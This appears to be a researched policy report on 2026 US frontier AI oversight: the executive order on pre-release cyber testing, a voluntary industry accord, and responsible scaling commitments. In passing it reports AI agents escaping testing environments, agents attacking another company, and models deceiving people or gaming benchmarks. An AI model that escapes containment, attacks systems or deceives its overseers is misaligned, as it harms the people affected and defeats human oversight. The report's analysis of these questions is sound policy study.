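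### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Mythos was part of the reason for the order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A hospital could use such a model to find and patch security flaws in its systems, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and shut the hospital down. In the plan, published nine months before the announcement, the White House had warned that AI might soon pose this kind of risk.

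An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump was due to sign the order at a ceremony on May 21, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the text could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Brennan Center cites press reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, played a key role in getting Trump to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the window to 30 days, and Trump signed the new version in private.

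The worry about competition had some basis. CAISI estimated in July that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind American models in cyber skills, so a three-month review could have used up most of an American company's lead. But the shorter window leaves defenders less time to prepare for a new model.

### From benchmark to trusted partners

Trump gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to set up the procedure: the Treasury, Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) and Defense (through the NSA). The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four main steps:

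1. **Benchmarks:** The departments develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. **Designation:** The departments set a threshold on those benchmarks. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
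3. **Government access:** A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must meet suitable conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use.
4. **Early release:** The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems.

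Developers can choose whether to take part. Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

The order also gave agencies tasks that could make early access more useful. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to find software flaws and coordinate patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital may have nobody who can use such a model well, so this help could matter more to it than early access.

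### An imagined model's path

Suppose an American company is finishing a model called Heron in the autumn of 2026 and decides to take part. The model and dates are invented, but the steps follow the executive order.

| Date | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The company asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model | How a company can tell that it should ask |
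| September 1–14 | Government testers run the classified benchmarks | How long they may take |
| September 14 | The NSA director decides that Heron has reached the threshold | Whether the company can appeal |
| September 15 | The company gives the government access for 30 days | Whether testers get a version without safeguards |
| By October 15 | The company and the government choose a bank, a software maker and an electricity company as trusted partners | What qualifies a partner |
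| October 15 | The partners start using Heron to look for flaws in their own systems | How long they have it before everyone else |
| November 16 | The company releases Heron to the public | Whether it must fix any problem first |

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though some accounts describe them as a period before public release. In Heron's case, the government gets access 62 days before the public does, because the company gives its partners a further month. Another company could release its model to the public the day after its partners got it.

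The government might also need access before the 30 days begin, because it has to test Heron to find out whether the model is covered. Counting those two weeks, officials have 44 days before the partners receive the model. A full 90-day window from September 15 would have ended on December 14.

Suppose that on October 10 the testers find that Heron can break into software that thousands of hospitals use. The clearinghouse could warn the software's maker, which would have just over five weeks to write a patch and persuade hospitals to install it before the public release. The White House wanted this preparation time when it argued for testing in the plan.

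The Brennan Center points out that the 30 days might run out before officials finish their tests, or while they and the developer still disagree about a fix. The order has no rule for either case, and the company could apparently release the model anyway. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized the lack of clear guidance on dealing with the threats that testers identify, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review.

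The procedure would work less well for an open-weight model, because defenders can prepare only before release. A foreign company also has little reason to request a test. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's own country. The Chinese models that CAISI tests would therefore probably be released without any warning period.

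### Whether companies could really refuse

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently alerted the department to a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The order's new benchmarks did not exist yet, and it gave the department only a consulting role in creating them.

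OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, cites this as evidence that the government now approves models individually under a system that is voluntary "in name only".

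Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation blog post published on the day of OpenAI's launch, called the program a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know which safety standards a company had to meet. The James Madison Institute, which favors free markets, warned that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on its approval. Those concessions might begin with safety and later extend to what a model may say.

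Conner also thinks the export controls contradict the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement. The contradiction is less clear legally, because the promise applies only to the section on testing and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Commerce could therefore use export controls without relying on the order. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because it cited no statute that would allow one.

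The evidence for de facto licensing consists of two cases in one month, both from before the framework was finished. OpenAI's limited preview lasted only 12 days, and the company had commercial reasons to keep good relations with the government. But Anthropic's experience would make any developer hesitate to refuse a request. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labeled it a "supply chain risk" in February. A federal judge ruled the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

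A company might accept a strict rule more easily than an unpredictable one. If the government published its standard, Heron's developer could test against it in August and fix any weaknesses before officials saw the model. Without one, the developer has to guess what would worry the government. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

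### The framework that nobody published

By early July, the administration was negotiating with companies over benchmarks, release timelines and access. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an announcement might come within a week, but it took a month. On August 3, a White House official said that the framework had met its deadline, and the administration arranged to brief companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

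Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework, which describes how companies and the government will work together, is not classified, but the White House declined to publish it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had also not disclosed when companies would start using it.

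The official's explanation was that the government does not have to publish everything that is unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. Only developers and researchers who need the criteria would see them. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmarks, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to do well or badly on them. It is much harder to justify for the rules on confidentiality, the timetable or the choice of partners, because these would not help attackers.

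OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans as saying that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Both reports can be true if officials changed the draft or held back the final text. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, so it may have changed less for the large developers than its secrecy suggested.

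Smaller developers had more reason to complain. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on September 9 that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Companies that know the terms can plan launches around them, while a startup that doesn't may learn about a 30-day review only after promising customers a date. The administration said it was talking to many more companies than the three that had commented on the draft, which could reduce this advantage but would not make the framework public.

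The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News checked again. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in mid-October, Conner (2026) could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay British tests until the American review was over. That request shows that the government was reviewing new models, but not whether it was using the framework to do so.

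By the end of November, there was still no clear public account of any model going through the whole procedure. The best sign that officials had not abandoned it is a November 12 White House meeting where Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross discussed pre-release tests under the June order. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official described the meeting.

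### From CAISI to the NSA

Executive Order 14409 is more specific than the plan about when and how to test, but it covers fewer risks and does not assign CAISI a role by name.

| | Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Not specified | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Method | Evaluations, with no threshold | Classified benchmarks, with a threshold |
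| Risks | Cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons, new security vulnerabilities | Cyberattacks |
| Lead | CAISI, working with other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Commerce Department | Leads through CAISI | Consulted through NIST on the design of the process |
| Developer's duty to take part | None | None |

The threshold is the most useful addition. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the benchmark as a basis for a workable mandatory system, and a stronger one than Biden's 2023 order. There is a good case for this view, because Biden's reporting duty applied mainly to models above a certain amount of training computation, which is only a rough guide to danger, while the NSA is supposed to measure the dangerous skill itself. But reaching the NSA's threshold leads only to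 an invitation to share the model, and the order does not call for any particular safeguard.

Because the order focuses narrowly on hacking, a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still not become a covered frontier model. CAISI could test such a model under its own agreements, but the order's provisions for a 30-day window and trusted partners would not apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. The report also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

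The NSA is a sensible choice for a hacking test because its staff know how serious attackers work and can use secret information about real vulnerabilities. CISA also has a large role, but according to the Brennan Center, it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The center also thinks that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. The order provided no funding, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

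The Commerce Department has a say in designing the process through NIST, and in October CAISI wrote the practices for rogue agents with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, according to the National Law Review. But the order does not list the Commerce Department among those the NSA director must consult before designating a model, so CAISI, the government's main civilian testing office, can help design the test but has no guaranteed say in the result.

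### One agency as author and judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, criticizes the order for giving the NSA director authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. Liu argues that the results are less credible because nobody outside the process has both the position and the expertise to catch a mistake.

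Suppose a model counts as covered if it can break into a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. Testers run it ten times, and it succeeds four times. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so the model might be wrongly treated as not covered. An outside reviewer would probably ask for more attempts. If the NSA has chosen and classified the test, the number of attempts and the threshold, the question may never come up.

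Liu made two proposals:

- The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
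- NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The first proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but not fully independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors some of these centers, so their staff might hesitate to contradict the agency. They could still catch technical errors, Liu's main concern. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense. With only 30 days available, the assessors would do better to check the benchmarks in advance than to repeat every test.

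The second proposal has few drawbacks. A bank that gets Heron a month before its competitors can fix its systems first, and a software company might use early access to build a better product. Conner imagines a worse case in which the government gives early access to one political party's national committee and refuses it to the other's. Published criteria would make such favoritism easier to spot without revealing how to hack a computer.

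The administration does not seem to have answered Liu publicly. Its best defense is probably that the NSA director must consult three other senior officials before deciding. Consulting them could expose a careless decision, but all three work for the president, and the order does not require any of them to repeat the test.

The NSA also has its own interest in the results, though Liu's argument does not depend on it. A flaw that a hospital wants to patch may help the agency break into a foreign network. The order allows restrictions on how the government uses a developer's model, but they would be part of the framework, which outsiders cannot read. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA may therefore be evaluating models that it wants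 to use.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The one-page document covers some of the risks missing from the June order, but relies on companies to manage them. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have:

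- controls that monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the process and receives the reports.

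The accord covers more of a model's life cycle than the order does. An agent that escapes from its testing environment can do harm long before any release date, as several companies had admitted over the summer. A 30-day review at the end of development would come too late to stop such an agent, but a working monitor might catch it.

Like the compliance audit in Illinois, an audit of these controls would not replace a test of what the model can do. Under the four commitments, the auditor's report goes to the company's board, and the company does not have to share it with the government or the public.

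The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories wrote only that turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time". They also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the commitments more precise. But Crowell & Moring warned of antitrust risk, because plaintiffs had already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

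Existing law could still put some pressure on the companies. The FTC had begun investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents.

The group changed its approach at the November 12 meeting, where officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that companies would be more willing to report them. Clayton, who leads the group, also said more companies might join the accord. Limiting liability is a reasonable way to get information that companies would otherwise hide. Protecting only companies that report promptly and fix the problem would be safer, because blanket protection would also help a company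 that had ignored its own auditor.

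## How much of the moderates' program the plan kept

The White House adopted most of what moderates had proposed on testing and research. It left out limits on dangerous models, and it opposed compulsory disclosure and international rules. Several moderate groups welcomed the plan anyway, probably in part because they had feared the government would stop testing models altogether.

### Responsible scaling and if-then commitments

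METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the idea of limits that depend on test results in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted every policy to have five components:

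- **Limits:** the test results that would show that going further is unsafe, or might be.
- **Protections:** the safeguards the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether the developer will pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments, and criticize the policy.

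METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, who later became CAISI's head of AI safety.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained it further in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). "If-then commitment" is another name for a conditional limit, and his main example concerns weapons:

1. The developer or a regulator chooses a tripwire, meaning a capability that triggers extra safeguards. Here it is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.
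2. The developer may release such a model only if determined people would reliably fail to get this help from it.
3. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights.
4. A developer that cannot meet these conditions does not release or even store the model until it can. In practice, it would probably pause development when a model came close to the tripwire.

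Karnofsky also listed ways to test whether a model is near the tripwire, from uplift studies with novices to cheaper tests that ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A low score on the questions is reassuring, but a high score is less conclusive, so he suggested leaving a buffer and starting the safeguards when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

Developers need the cheaper tests because trials with novices are expensive and slow. To show with about 95 percent confidence that novices with the model succeed less than 10 percent of the time, testers would need to see 29 novices in a row fail. If the true rate were 10 percent, that would happen slightly less than 5 percent of the time. On Karnofsky's assumptions, testing 29 novices would cost about $1.45 million and take six months. Few companies would wait that long for each new model.

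Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary commitments would be enough. In September 2024, Karnofsky imagined one to two years in which more organizations would publish commitments, followed by industry standards and outside audits. He thought regulation might be possible in as little as two years. He was too optimistic about audits, since the first compulsory ones, in Illinois, will not begin until 2028.

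### Why moderates are willing to wait for evidence

Moderates expect dangerous capabilities to show up in tests while there is still time to act, and developers to be able to build adequate safeguards if they work at it. If they are right, limits on AI models can wait for evidence, and people can use the models that turn out to be harmless. Someone who thinks alignment is easy has little reason to prepare limits, while someone who thinks it is nearly impossible will want to stop development now, because tests might give no useful warning or the developer might have no safeguard that works.

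METR argued that people who disagree about the size of the risk could accept this approach. Provided the tests were accurate enough, development would stop if they found dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise. Karnofsky similarly argued that people who expect danger soon would get safeguards soon, while skeptics should expect little burden beyond the tests.

Some supporters also saw the approach as a better version of a pause. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that general calls to pause AI are too vague, while "evaluation-gated scaling" gives developers a concrete rule about when they may continue. If a company names a test result that will make it stop, other people can check whether it did, whereas a company that only promises to be careful can always claim to have kept its promise.

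This argument fails if the tests miss the danger, if no adequate safeguard exists, or if the developer continues anyway. METR accepted that current protections might not be enough for some capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research, which could quickly produce even more dangerous systems. It thought a policy might then have to commit a company to an indefinite pause. Karnofsky added that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that if-then commitments do not suit harms that build up through many small incidents.

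*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, raises a harder objection. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that companies should pause now because models have since met or nearly met all such conditions and nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate.

The conclusion does not follow as easily as the post suggests. Deception in a laboratory test may be a warning sign without being an immediate danger, and Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. But the objection identifies a real weakness, because people who choose a threshold after seeing what a model can do will always be tempted to set it slightly higher.

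Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to test results, but the plan does not do this. Transformer describes a proposal for a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a particular model capability, to possible policy responses. Officials who received an alarming test result would then at least have a starting point.

### What moderates asked for in 2025

The White House received comments on the coming plan from many kinds of organizations, including OpenAI, Google, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Business Roundtable and MITRE, according to Just Security.

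Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with developers. It also wanted NIST to develop national security evaluations with the companies, classified computing for the tests, and a government team that understood both AI and national security. As examples of the danger, it reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious.

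Anthropic also proposed an order for these steps. It said the government should first build the capacity to produce and weigh evidence on whether AI systems posed critical national security risks, and then require developers to test for those risks if there was evidence of them.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called for third-party national security audits of advanced AI in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) and described them as the top priority for the administration's AI policy. It also asked for more research on explaining AI systems, better data on cyber incidents, and a requirement that frontier developers take part in emergency planning.

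METR wrote in its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it had tested models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their developers, typically before release, and had advised many leading developers on their plans for strengthening safeguards as models improved. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) focused on building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries, and preparing to adapt as the technology changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, wanted powerful systems to be reliable and to stay under human control.

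### Ten elements compared

The table combines these proposals into ten elements. The second column is a judgment about the plan's text in July 2025, and "opposed" means the White House argued or acted against the element.

| Element | July 2025 | Wording in the plan | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government capacity to test | Kept | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" | CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but had only about 30 staff and no permanent director in November |
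| Pre-release access | Weakened | "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with no mention of timing | Five developers have agreements; an executive order invites early access to models with strong hacking skills |
| Evaluation science | Kept | "Support the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" | NIST has a testing program with hidden data; CAISI helped develop a chemistry benchmark |
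| Interpretability funding | Kept | "Launch a technology development program" | AI Forge has started, but showed no awards in November |
| Capability thresholds | Absent | Names areas of risk but no level of capability | The government has a classified threshold for hacking skills only |
| Conditional limits | Absent | Release is "fundamentally up to the developer" | No general federal rule; the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic |
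| Compulsory disclosure | Opposed | Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" | California's law is in force; most duties in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027 |
| Outside audits | Absent | No action calls for audits of developers | Six companies promised to hire an outside auditor; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Weakened | "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" | Federal agencies ask for voluntary reports; state laws make some reports compulsory |
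| International coordination | Opposed | Criticizes international efforts that advocated "burdensome regulations" | The White House asked two developers to delay British tests; the United States and China agreed to hold talks |

The White House kept three elements of the moderates' program, weakened two, left out three and opposed two. The three it kept produce knowledge about AI models and don't require developers to do anything.

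Some of these judgments are debatable. I marked pre-release access as weakened because the 2024 agreements provided for government access before and after release, while the plan mentions only a partnership. One could object that the plan did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI later signed more.

Conditional limits are more fairly described as absent from the plan than as opposed. The White House wrote that the decision to release a model belongs to its developer, which could count as opposition. But that sentence still allows a company to set limits for itself, and it appears in a passage encouraging open models.

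There is a stronger case that the White House opposed compulsory disclosure, because it praised Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI, which ended the federal reporting duty. But it accepted some disclosure, since it let developers release their evaluations to meet its rule on political neutrality.

The White House wanted allies to match American export controls and adopt the DNA screening it proposed for biosecurity, but it objected to shared rules on developing AI. METR had mentioned treaties as one way to enforce limits, and Karnofsky thought international coordination would probably be necessary, because companies in one country might otherwise race ahead while those in another held back.

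Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS argued that the White House's focus on beating China downplayed the danger that powerful AI systems operating outside any human's control pose to both countries. They suggested, for example, an agreement to preserve models' habit of reasoning in ordinary human language, which makes them easier to control. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is a first step toward what Guest and O'Brien wanted, but the two governments have not announced any shared limit on models.

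Most of the movement toward the moderates' program after July 2025 came from state legislators and alarming events, such as the arrival of Mythos and the agents' escapes in the summer of 2026, rather than the plan.

### Praise from moderates and from industry

Much of the early reaction from moderate groups was favorable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI praised the provisions on national security evaluations, interpretability and incident response. He even included the section on deregulation among his ten highlights, because the White House had not proposed a broad ban on state AI laws. He thought the threat to withhold AI funding from states would have little effect, since he could find hardly any such funding. But five months later, Trump threatened to withhold states' funding for high-speed internet instead.

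In IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the institute listed priorities of its own that the White House had adopted, including evaluations led by CAISI and better preparation for AI incidents. Its staff also identified several gaps, as the collection of their reactions by IAPS shows:

- Oscar Delaney found the plan light on transparency from American developers. He was particularly concerned about models that companies use internally before releasing them, and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers.
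- Jenny Marron pointed out that the executive orders released with the plan promoted AI development, and asked whether the security provisions would get orders too. The first major one came in June 2026.
- Cara Labrador argued that the government should not penalize states for filling a regulatory vacuum.
- Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien wanted Congress to put CAISI into law and give it enough resources.

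Ee and O'Brien also said that CAISI's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks before the plan appeared. This helps explain why the moderates were so pleased, even though the White House had adopted only part of their program. In early 2025 they had reason to fear that the government would close its testing office, but in July the White House gave that office more work.

Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the evaluation provisions. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke compared the evaluations ecosystem that the White House wanted to the drug approval system at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison is too generous, because CAISI cannot block the release of a model the way the FDA can keep a drug off the market. Nonnecke warned, however, that the plan's funding conditions for states and purchasing rules on ideological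 bias could make AI policy more partisan.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed CAISI's role and the research on interpretability, control and robustness. But Anthropic wanted leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, and wished the White House had done more on this. It preferred one national standard but opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government did not. It also objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China.

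The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that had also commented on the plan, was "heartened" that Trump's recent AI orders covered many of the issues it had raised (IST, 2025). Partnership on AI, a coalition, approved of CAISI's role in bringing agencies and researchers together, but wanted the government to involve the people AI policy will affect (*Understanding the US AI Action Plan*).

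Critics of the plan saw it as an industry wish list. Evidence for this view includes the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of endorsements published a day after the plan. Meta welcomed "the right regulatory environment for companies like ours", and NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the administration for asking where it could help and otherwise getting out of the way. Chevron and the National Mining Association were enthusiastic about the energy provisions. Of the first 39 endorsements, only Anthropic's and the Business Software Alliance's mention testing or evaluation.

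Praise from industry does not prove that a policy is bad. At least one company, Anthropic, also wanted the testing provisions, and most of what it requested on evaluations in March appeared in some form in the July plan. The critics have better evidence in the requests that the White House did not adopt. It left out the audits that the Center for AI Policy proposed and the public reporting that Anthropic wanted, both of which would have placed duties on developers.

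### Whether companies kept their own limits

The White House's approach would be less risky if companies reliably limited themselves. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, three leading developers had published detailed frameworks, but they had not made equally firm promises:

- OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, and would not develop one further if it rated the model above "high".
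- Anthropic matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and promised to pause release and development if necessary to keep that commitment.
- Google DeepMind described dangerous levels of capability and possible safeguards, but decided case by case which safeguards a model needed.

Thirteen more companies had said that they intended to publish frameworks in the same spirit by the Paris summit of February 2025.

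Conditional limits did affect some companies' behavior. Anthropic activated its third level of protections, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. These protections aim to make the model's weights harder to steal and to prevent people from using the model to develop weapons. Anthropic described the step as a precaution and did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous, which is how Karnofsky's buffer is supposed to work.

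But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could therefore continue in a close race, which is when a promise to pause matters most because companies are most tempted to cut corners.

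The moderates had expected this problem. In 2023, METR suggested that a policy could let a developer continue if it believed its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including campaigning for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky proposed a similar escape clause for when a company outside the system was close to building more capable models.

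Anthropic's change therefore fits a weakness that its supporters had already identified. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But this is also the best argument for a rule that applies to every developer, which the White House did not propose.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is more encouraging. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's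 most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

This resembles an if-then commitment, with a capability that triggers safeguards before a wider release. But OpenAI chose the threshold and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough. It was also under unusual pressure because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The case shows that a company may keep a voluntary limit when it has strong reasons to be careful, though Anthropic's change shows that it may also rewrite a limit that becomes too burdensome.

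### Testing as a foundation or a substitute

Supporters of the plan can argue that testing has to come first. A law that requires safeguards for models above a certain capability is useless if nobody can measure that capability. Anthropic made this argument in its March comment, and METR thought that companies' experience with their own policies would give regulators practices to copy and people to hire. Experienced testers are scarce, so a government that waited for a disaster to recruit them would be late.

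Events since July 2025 support this argument only in part. The federal government adopted a capability threshold eleven months after the plan, as predicted. But Trump's order followed Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and it gave the decision on each model to the NSA instead of CAISI. The state laws draw even less on federal testing, because they rely mainly on company disclosures. Congress has not passed the draft Great American AI Act, the proposal that would build most directly on CAISI's work.

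The opposing argument is that testing without consequences takes the place of limits. Politicians can point to the tests when voters ask what they are doing about AI, and companies can cite them when opposing new rules. There is some evidence for this too. The White House relied on voluntary testing while it opposed Utah's bill, and OpenAI cited federal testing expertise when it argued for a single set of national rules.

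Voluntary testing did not prevent three states from passing laws, or members of both parties in Congress from drafting bills with compulsory audits. Nobody can know what Congress would have done if CAISI had closed in 2025, but the plan's tests do not seem to have satisfied the people who wanted firmer rules. The White House's hostility to regulation is a simpler explanation for the lack of federal limits than complacency caused by testing.

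Whether testing can lead to limits depends heavily on who sees the results. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model triples novices' success at a task similar to making a pathogen. If CAISI publishes a summary, Congress can hold a hearing, state regulators can question the developer, and rival companies can check their own models. If the report stays inside the executive branch, only officials there can act on it, and they have no agreed response to such a finding. Ordering CAISI to pause its public reports therefore weakened the best defense of the White House's approach.

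CAISI could move closer to the moderates' program without a new law by adopting another of Karnofsky's suggestions. He thought government institutes could publish nonbinding guidance on where the tripwires should be and which safeguards should go with them, so that the public could compare it with the companies' own promises. Some of the thresholds would probably be wrong, and developers could ignore them, but a company that released a model above one would at least have to explain why.
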